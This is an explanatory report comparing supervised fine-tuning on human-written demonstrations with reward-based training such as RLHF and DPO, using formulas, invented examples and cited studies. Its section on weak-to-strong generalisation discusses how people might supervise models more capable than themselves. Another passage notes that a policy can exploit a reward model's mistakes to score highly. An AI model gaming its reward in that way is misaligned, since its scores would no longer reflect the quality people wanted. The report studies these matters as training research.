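# Fine-Tuning Strong Language Models on Human-Written Text Compared with Training Them on Rewards

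## Two ways to change a trained language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to continue text taken from a large part of the public web, along with books, computer code and academic papers. Post-training then turns it into a model that answers questions or writes summaries on request. Developers mainly use two post-training methods. In the first, they collect responses that people wrote and make the model more likely to produce them. In the second, they let the model write its own responses, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

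### Tokens, prediction and the base model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. According to the same guide, models until recently miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as chunks rather than individual letters.

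Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The probability of a whole passage $s$ is therefore a product, one factor per token:

$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $s_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Pre-training adjusts the parameters to make real text probable. The penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Modern models are pre-trained on trillions of tokens.

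The result, before any further training, is a base model. It continues text, which is often different from answering. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that a base model given a question about the capital of France might carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling out a list of quiz questions. In a real example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, received the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, which shows that it had the fact, but then continued with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. Lambert describes light post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already has, but doubts that this description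 fits the much heavier post-training of the leading models.

### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs pairs: a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ for the model to imitate. A response that a person wrote for this purpose is a demonstration. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

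Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but Lambert describes two practical changes. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers, not questions. They also use a lower learning rate. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT.

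Each update raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, given the tokens before it. Responses that nobody demonstrated lose probability only because the total must stay at one. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, saying that SFT acts as if every token in the example had earned a reward of 1. But a token that already had a probability of 99 per cent barely changes the model, while a token at 1 per cent changes it a lot. Most of the change therefore comes from tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability, whether they reflect the human writer's good ideas or mistakes.

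Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

### Learning from rewards

Reward-based training needs prompts and some way of scoring a response. No one has to write the response. In the set-up of *Select and Improve* (2026), for example, the reward function returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is to maximise expected reward, the average score the model would collect if it answered the prompts again and again:

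$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Training needs the gradient of this quantity, the direction in which to move the parameters so that it rises. A reader's verdict on a paragraph has no derivative, which looks like an obstacle. The way round it is an identity from calculus. For a single prompt, $J$ is the sum over all responses of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only the first factor depends on the parameters, and its gradient equals $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Substituting gives the basic policy gradient:

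$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

The reward is a single number for each response. The system samples some responses, scores them, multiplies each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and averages the results.

SFT and reward-based training both move the parameters in the direction that makes a response more probable, multiplied by a weight. In SFT a person supplies the response and the weight is always 1, whereas in reward-based training the model supplies the response and the weight depends on how good it is. This weight can be negative, since developers usually subtract a baseline such as the average reward for the prompt. If four sampled answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5 and their weights are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then makes the best answer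 more probable and the two worst less probable. A set of demonstrations contains no such information about which answers to avoid.

Rewards usually provide less detailed feedback than demonstrations. A 300-token demonstration supplies 300 separate targets, while a 300-token response usually gets a single score for the whole text. Simple versions of the method apply that score equally to all 300 tokens.

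### Turning comparisons into a reward

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but the score for a summary or a short story has to come from a person's judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, observes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human reactions to several models. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and that choice is one item of training data.

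A reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point corresponds to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points to 88 per cent. To fit the scores, developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

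This formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset averaged 0. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates a summary above the average reference summary. The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying quality and that disagreement between people is random variation around it. Liu and colleagues stress that real feedback is subjective and differs from person to person, so a fitted reward is at best an approximation.

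Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model learned from people's preferences between responses. A language model can also supply the preferences instead of people. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO doesn't need new responses to be sampled during training, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run.

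### KL divergence, in two directions

Both methods move a probability distribution, and the standard measure of how far apart two distributions are is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The average runs over the first distribution, $P$, so swapping the two changes the answer. Take an invented case with two outcomes. On some prompt, human writers produce a careful reply half the time and a careless one half the time. A model produces the careful reply 90 per cent of the time. With the humans first, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)=0.51$. With the model first, it is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.37$. The gap between the two widens as the model becomes more careful:

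| Model's share of careful replies | Forward KL (humans first) | Reverse KL (model first) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

If the model gave up careless replies altogether, the forward divergence would be infinite, while the reverse one would stop at 0.69.

SFT minimises the forward divergence. The divergence from the demonstrations to the model equals the average SFT loss minus the entropy of the demonstrations (a measure of their variety), and changing the model doesn't affect that entropy. In the example, the loss is therefore lowest when 50 per cent of the model's replies are careful, a smaller share than it started with. Reducing the loss moves the model towards that share, but actual fine-tuning is brief and takes small steps, so the model may stop well before reaching it.

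The reverse kind appears in RLHF, where developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after SFT. They maximise expected reward minus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

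$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse divergence from the policy to the ideal policy $\pi^*$. Suppose the reference model writes careful and careless replies equally often, and the reward is 1 for careful and 0 for careless. With $\beta=1$ the ideal policy is careful 73 per cent of the time, and with $\beta=0.25$ it is careful 98 per cent of the time. It no longer matches the human mixture, because the reward ranks the two kinds of reply and the demonstrations did not. But the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response that the reference model would never write still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

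Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's text close to the text the reward model was trained on. A policy whose text differs more can get high scores because of the reward model's mistakes.

### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained. Text from any other source, including human demonstrations, is off-policy. Lambert notes that "on-policy" strictly covers only text from the model's current version, but that researchers working on preference training often also use the term for text the same model generated before that training stage began.

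The distinction matters because the model changes while it trains. According to *TMS* (2026), the target in SFT stays fixed as the policy changes, whereas in reinforcement learning the sampled responses change with the policy. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) likens SFT to behaviour cloning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. A known weakness of copying is that the model trains by predicting each token after words a person wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own words, and one odd phrase can lead it into a passage unlike any demonstration. On-policy training includes such passages and scores the results.

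### The usual order

Developers have usually combined the methods by starting with supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then applying reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used this sequence for summaries in 2020, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard recipe for general assistants in 2022. Supervised fine-tuning comes first because a base model that rambles produces little worth scoring with a reward model. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. All of this took far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, InstructGPT's base model. Labellers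 nonetheless preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. More recent recipes add stages and repeat them.

### Strong models and noisy examples

In this report, a model is strong at a task if its typical output is already at least as good as the average human example it would train on. Strength depends on the task and the examples as much as on the model, so the same system may be strong at summarising forum posts and weak at writing short stories. Noisy demonstrations are human examples that vary in quality and include errors, careless work or inconsistent style. More demonstrations of the same mixed kind only make SFT fit that mixture more accurately, whereas the noise in many measurements averages out with more data.

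Almost any human answer, even a noisy one, was worth copying for the base model whose text wandered from a president to a gambling law. But if a strong model already writes better than the average human example, what does copying those examples do to it?

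## What a model learns by imitating human-written examples

Taken to its limit, supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the annotators' full mix of good and bad texts, which would make a strong model worse. In practice the results are often better than this, but how much better depends on the task and on the kind of mistakes the annotators make.

### The average writer as the target

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out the limit for a group of $k$ experts who all answer the same prompts. Let $f_i(y\mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The distribution with the lowest possible loss is the plain average of the experts:

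$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

The expected quality of this mixture is the average of the experts' expected qualities. An average can't exceed its largest member, so a model that samples from $\hat f$ can't beat the best expert on average. The proof assumes that the model has unlimited data and can fit anything, and that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt. If chemists answered the chemistry questions and lawyers the legal ones, a model that imitated them all could beat any one of them over the full set, but its answers would still be no better on average than the demonstrations.

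Suppose a reliable grader marks texts out of 100, and the marks for the annotators' texts follow a bell curve with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 15. A model that imitates the annotators perfectly will also average 55. A model that averaged 40 before training therefore gains 15 points, while one that averaged 60 loses 5, even though 37 per cent of the texts it trained on score above 60. The model also reproduces the spread of the annotators' marks. If the stronger model had a standard deviation of 5 before training, the share of its texts scoring below 50 would rise from 2 per cent to 37 per cent.

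Ten times as many texts from the same annotators would change none of these numbers, but selecting among the texts would:

| Training texts (invented case) | Average mark | Model that started at 40 | Model that started at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55 | +15 | −5 |
| Only those above 60 | 70 | +30 | +10 |

Selecting the better human-written texts requires a grader who can recognise them, and that grader could just as well grade texts written by the model. This choice arises in practice. While building Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's developers found that the model's outputs were often competitive with their annotators' writing. The loss of 5 points also comes from the target alone, and doesn't include any harm from forgetting or from training on unfamiliar text.

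### Format from a few examples

A short round of fine-tuning can change how a model answers without changing much of what it knows. In the best-known test of this idea, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, the team wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, to 300 prompts with those of other systems as they stood in April 2023. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. GPT-4 won most of its comparisons, but LIMA tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

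To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Adding 30 example conversations to the 1,000 single-answer training examples raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45 to 76 per cent, which is hard to explain if the model had to learn conversation from scratch.

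The LIMA experiments with a smaller model bear more directly on noisy demonstrations. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the model's helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, as graded by ChatGPT. Increasing the number of filtered answers sixteenfold had no effect. This matches the invented table, where selecting examples helps but adding more does not. As LIMA's training went on, the model also assigned lower probability to held-out human answers while the quality of its own answers rose, so the benefit evidently did not come from matching human text ever more closely.

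Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. Over 1,000 examples, 77.7 per cent of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its first three. The others were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals. This comparison probably understates how much the two models differ, because the base model was always given the chat model's earlier words, and the first few words of an answer can steer the rest.

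If fine-tuning changes so little, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues preceded each question to a base model with short instructions and three carefully styled examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. AI judges gave Mistral 7B an average of 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, against 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. The weaker Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt, below the 4.47 for its RLHF version. Lin and colleagues said that coding and mathematics might still need fine-tuning.

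Results in mathematics count against the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the maths-trained model solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their solutions, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24 per cent. A preference test of this kind can favour an answer for its style even when the answer is wrong, so LIMA's win rates are weaker evidence of ability than they appear. In the same study, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, whereas reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500.

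Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of the word "superficial". They replace it with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

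This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum, so any program that works gives only an upper limit. On the same school maths test, the base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to only 78.4 per cent. The first large gain therefore takes little information, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, and the last few points take much more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found.

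Fine-tuning can make a model better or worse at using its knowledge in its answers, even when the knowledge itself stays intact. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could usually tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the model's own answers could not, and post-training made them worse on average. With negated statements, several base models represented the truth but answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Correct labels can also teach a model something false about a different kind of text. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning set, the model became better at spotting AI authorship in newspaper and textbook passages, but it now tended to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI chat messages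 as human-written.

The hypothesis also barely covers unusually good demonstrations. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough examples may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. This possibility matters for fine-tuning on celebrated writers' work.

Fine-tuning a strong model on examples from mediocre annotators seems fairly low-risk where content and style are separate. A model that knows more chemistry than its annotators may pick up their layout without losing its knowledge of chemistry. The risk seems greater for fiction and essays, because style is a large part of their quality and seems to transfer fastest from a few examples.

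### Scattered errors and shared errors

Annotators' mistakes can also cancel out if the model doesn't sample directly from its learned distribution. Developers can set a temperature $\tau$, which usually works by raising each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the most likely token.

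Suppose, in another invented case, that annotators answer questions with ten options. They pick the right one 55 per cent of the time and scatter their errors evenly, 5 per cent on each of the nine wrong options. A model that fits this perfectly and samples at temperature 1 is right 55 per cent of the time, just like the annotators. At temperature 0.5 it is right 93 per cent of the time:

$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.55^2+9\times 0.05^2}=0.93$$

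If most of the human-written examples for each question give the right answer, a model that imitates them accurately and always picks the likeliest answer will always be right. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which a group can do better than any of its members.

Now suppose one question in ten contains a trap, and on these questions 30 per cent of annotators choose the right answer while 60 per cent choose the same wrong one. The model's most likely answer to these questions is always wrong, so choosing it every time cuts accuracy on them from 30 per cent to zero. Accuracy over the whole set still rises from 52.5 to 90 per cent, but the remaining errors are all ones that most annotators make. Adding more annotators of the same kind would only make the model more confident in these wrong answers.

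Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained small models to predict the text of games from Lichess, an online chess server, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model did not outperform the players in its data at any setting.

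Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak players blundering in many different ways. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, and averaging removes the slips. Averaging does not turn 1500 play into 2000 play, because players rated 1500 tend to lack the same skills. In support of this explanation, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 dataset than in the 1000 dataset. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by much more at a few critical moments. They describe the effect as removing errors and say it gives no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of a human expert.

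The right answer can win a vote even when most labels are wrong, if the wrong labels are split among different answers. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated three annotators who each labelled a third of the questions and were right 90, 10 and 10 per cent of the time, so only 37 per cent of the labels were correct. On a test with four options per question, the wrong labels were split among three answers, about 21 per cent each, so the right answer still led. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 780-million-parameter model reached 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent with correct labels. On a test with two options, all the wrong labels went to the same answer, and accuracy was 26 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 78 per cent with correct labels.

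Training can recover much of this loss if it uses information about who produced each label. Ghiasvand and colleagues' method estimates each annotator's reliability during training, without correct answers to check against, and gives unreliable annotators less weight. It brought the two results back to 70 and 76 per cent. It also raised a smaller model's accuracy from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent on labels from real crowd workers who had flagged personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, although the researchers had selected only the most and least reliable workers. It made almost no difference on a dataset whose annotators were all about equally good.

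Voting works less well for open-ended writing. Two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common, so there is no single option for good writers to agree on. Choosing the most likely token at each step should remove one annotator's typing errors, but it also favours common phrases over unusual good ones. If most annotators pad their answers, voting preserves the padding.

### Strong students with weak teachers

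One of the REALM results doesn't fit the voting explanation. In a variant of the four-option test, the annotators' errors favoured the option after the right one. That wrong option received about 42 per cent of the labels and the right answer 37, so a vote would have chosen wrongly. The fine-tuned model was still right 58 per cent of the time. It could probably answer many of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, and "one letter after the correct one" is a hard rule to learn in 200 training steps.

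Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect on a large scale at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model from the GPT-4 family on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

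$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student trained on weak labels}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students |
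| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%; almost never over 20% |

The lowest figures came from the task closest to judging the quality of writing, and Burns and colleagues left open why.

They point out that with unlimited data and training, the student would copy its teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. Their students had started to do this. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to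 do so.

The type of mistake mattered as much as the number. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students on two sets of labels with the same error rate. When the errors were random, the student far outperformed its labels. When the errors came from a teacher that used a subset of the student's own internal features, the student could reproduce them easily and hardly improved on the teacher. In a more extreme test, they included the weak teacher's answer in each question, so the student only had to repeat it. The share of the gap it recovered fell from around 20 per cent to almost nothing.

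To discourage the student from copying its teacher, Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The term helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in ability.

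A model fine-tuned on annotators' texts can end up better than the annotators but worse than it was before, because the measure compares it with the annotators and not with its own starting point. In the invented example, the annotators average 55 and the model averages 60 before fine-tuning. If excellent examples would bring the model to 75, the gap to be recovered runs from 55 to 75. Recovering 10 per cent of it would leave the model at 57, worse than before, and recovering 50 per cent would bring it to 65. The break-even point is 25 per cent. The OpenAI figures come from labels and chess moves, so they can't show whether a writing task would fall above or below that point.

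Burns and colleagues report one comparison with the models before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse, even though the solutions they trained on contained no mistakes.

Later work has mostly studied the limits of the effect. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the share of the gap recovered falls steadily as the teacher gets weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and attributes the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It warns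 against training for too long, which is consistent with the falling accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes using the weak labels for only some examples, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what pre-training contributes.

Pre-training may also make human teachers less useful than small models, which Burns and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their experiment. Their students had not been pre-trained to predict a small model's mistakes, and were rather bad at copying them. But every base model is pre-trained to predict what people write, including careless answers and common misconceptions, so human errors may be much easier for it to imitate.

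## How imitation can make a strong model worse

Fine-tuning a model on only correct answers can still make it worse. Most of the experiments that found this damage used correct examples, and in several of them an AI model wrote the examples, so human mistakes can't explain it. More often, the damage depends on how much the examples differ from what the model would have written itself, and on how long or how hard the developers train on them.

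### Unfamiliar wording

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) compared human answers with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5's answers to the same questions. They fine-tuned two smaller chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on one dataset at a time. They took 1,000 examples from each of the maths and common-sense datasets, where the human answers included the working or an explanation as well as the result.

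| Model and task (per cent correct) | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, school maths | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 |
| Mistral, algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 |
| Mistral, common sense | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama, school maths | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| Llama, algebra | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama, common sense | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

Training on human answers never lowered a model's score on the task the answers came from, but it did lower scores on other tasks. Mistral scored 41.3 per cent in school maths before this training, 25.8 per cent after training on human explanations of common-sense questions, and 46.2 per cent after training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. Llama's corresponding scores were 35.0, 13.2 and 37.9 per cent.

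Not all the losses in this study are evidence that human text does harm. When Llama trained on 82 programming problems, its school maths score fell to 7 per cent with human code, but it also fell to 12.5 per cent with GPT-4's code and 30 per cent with Claude's. Ren and colleagues used ten times their usual learning rate for this one combination of model and dataset, because the model learned too little at lower rates. The tiny dataset and high learning rate are probably enough to explain much of the damage.

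For the other results they propose what could be called the familiarity hypothesis: a model learns better from answers that it already considered likely. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Before fine-tuning, both models had much lower perplexity on answers written by an AI, even a different one, than on answers written by humans.

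Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 shows more of its reasoning. Its algebra solutions averaged 327 tokens, about twice as many as the human ones. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for longer, step-by-step solutions of about 450 tokens. Mistral scored 23.9 per cent on algebra after training on these, compared with 30.2 per cent after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers. It scored 22.3 per cent after training on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded step by step. More detail than GPT-4 gives by default didn't help, although the human solutions might still have been too brief.

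Ren and colleagues ran a better test that kept the content fixed. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by perplexity. In algebra, Mistral scored 30.3 per cent with the familiar wording (perplexity 2.1) and 23.1 with the unfamiliar wording (4.7). The scores were 60.0 and 54.7 in school maths, and 72.2 and 70.2 on common-sense questions. Wording alone therefore made a difference of about 5 points in school maths, where the whole gap between human and GPT-4 answers was 16. Familiarity seems to explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. An unfamiliar paraphrase may also be a less clear explanation, which would make it worse training material for any model.

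If unfamiliar wording is the problem, the model can restate the human answers in its own words before training on them, a method often called self-distillation. Ren and colleagues showed Mistral two examples of the change they wanted, had it rewrite every human answer, and kept only the rewrites that still reached the right result. In school maths, they kept 74 per cent of the rewrites, and training on these instead of the human answers raised the score from 43.4 to 51.0 per cent. On the common-sense questions the gain was only 1 point. In algebra they kept just 24 per cent, or about 240 problems, and training on these gave 19.6 per cent, compared with 17.4 for the original human answers to the same problems.

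The human content still mattered. Mistral scored 58.6 per cent on the common-sense questions when trained only on its own correct answers, against 68.0 with the human explanations. Many of its answers had reached the right option through bad reasoning, which a filter that checks only the option can't catch. Ren and colleagues got better results by having GPT-4 correct Mistral's answers while changing as little as possible. Trained on these corrected answers, Mistral scored 56.2 per cent in school maths and 31.4 in algebra, close to or above its scores with GPT-4's own answers, although the corrected answers were shorter on average.

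Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) found that Mistral learned school maths better from step-by-step answers than from Claude's direct ones, even though the direct ones had slightly lower perplexity. Their alternative measures perplexity after showing the model one of its own answers to another question as a sample of its style. Choosing training answers this way gave an average accuracy of 64.2 per cent across their tasks, compared with 63.0 for the average method of producing answers. Nearly all the candidate answers came from AI models, so we can infer little from this small gain about the larger step from human to AI wording.

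Restating human answers in the model's usual style suits tasks where the useful part is a fact or a line of reasoning, but it suits literary prose much less. If developers want a model to learn how a good essayist writes, restating the essays removes most of what they want it to learn.

### The pull of unlikely tokens

Why should unfamiliar text be worse to learn from? Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, looked for the answer in the update itself, by writing the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. Take one prompt $x$ with one demonstration $y^*$. SFT moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which involves no sampling. Now write this as a sum over all possible responses, using an indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ that equals 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else, and both multiply and divide by the model's probability:

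$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The first factor turns the sum into an average over responses sampled from the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

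The fine-tuning gradient is the basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, multiplied by a weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight is the flaw. It is enormous when the demonstration is improbable, and they say this makes the gradient too large and training unstable.

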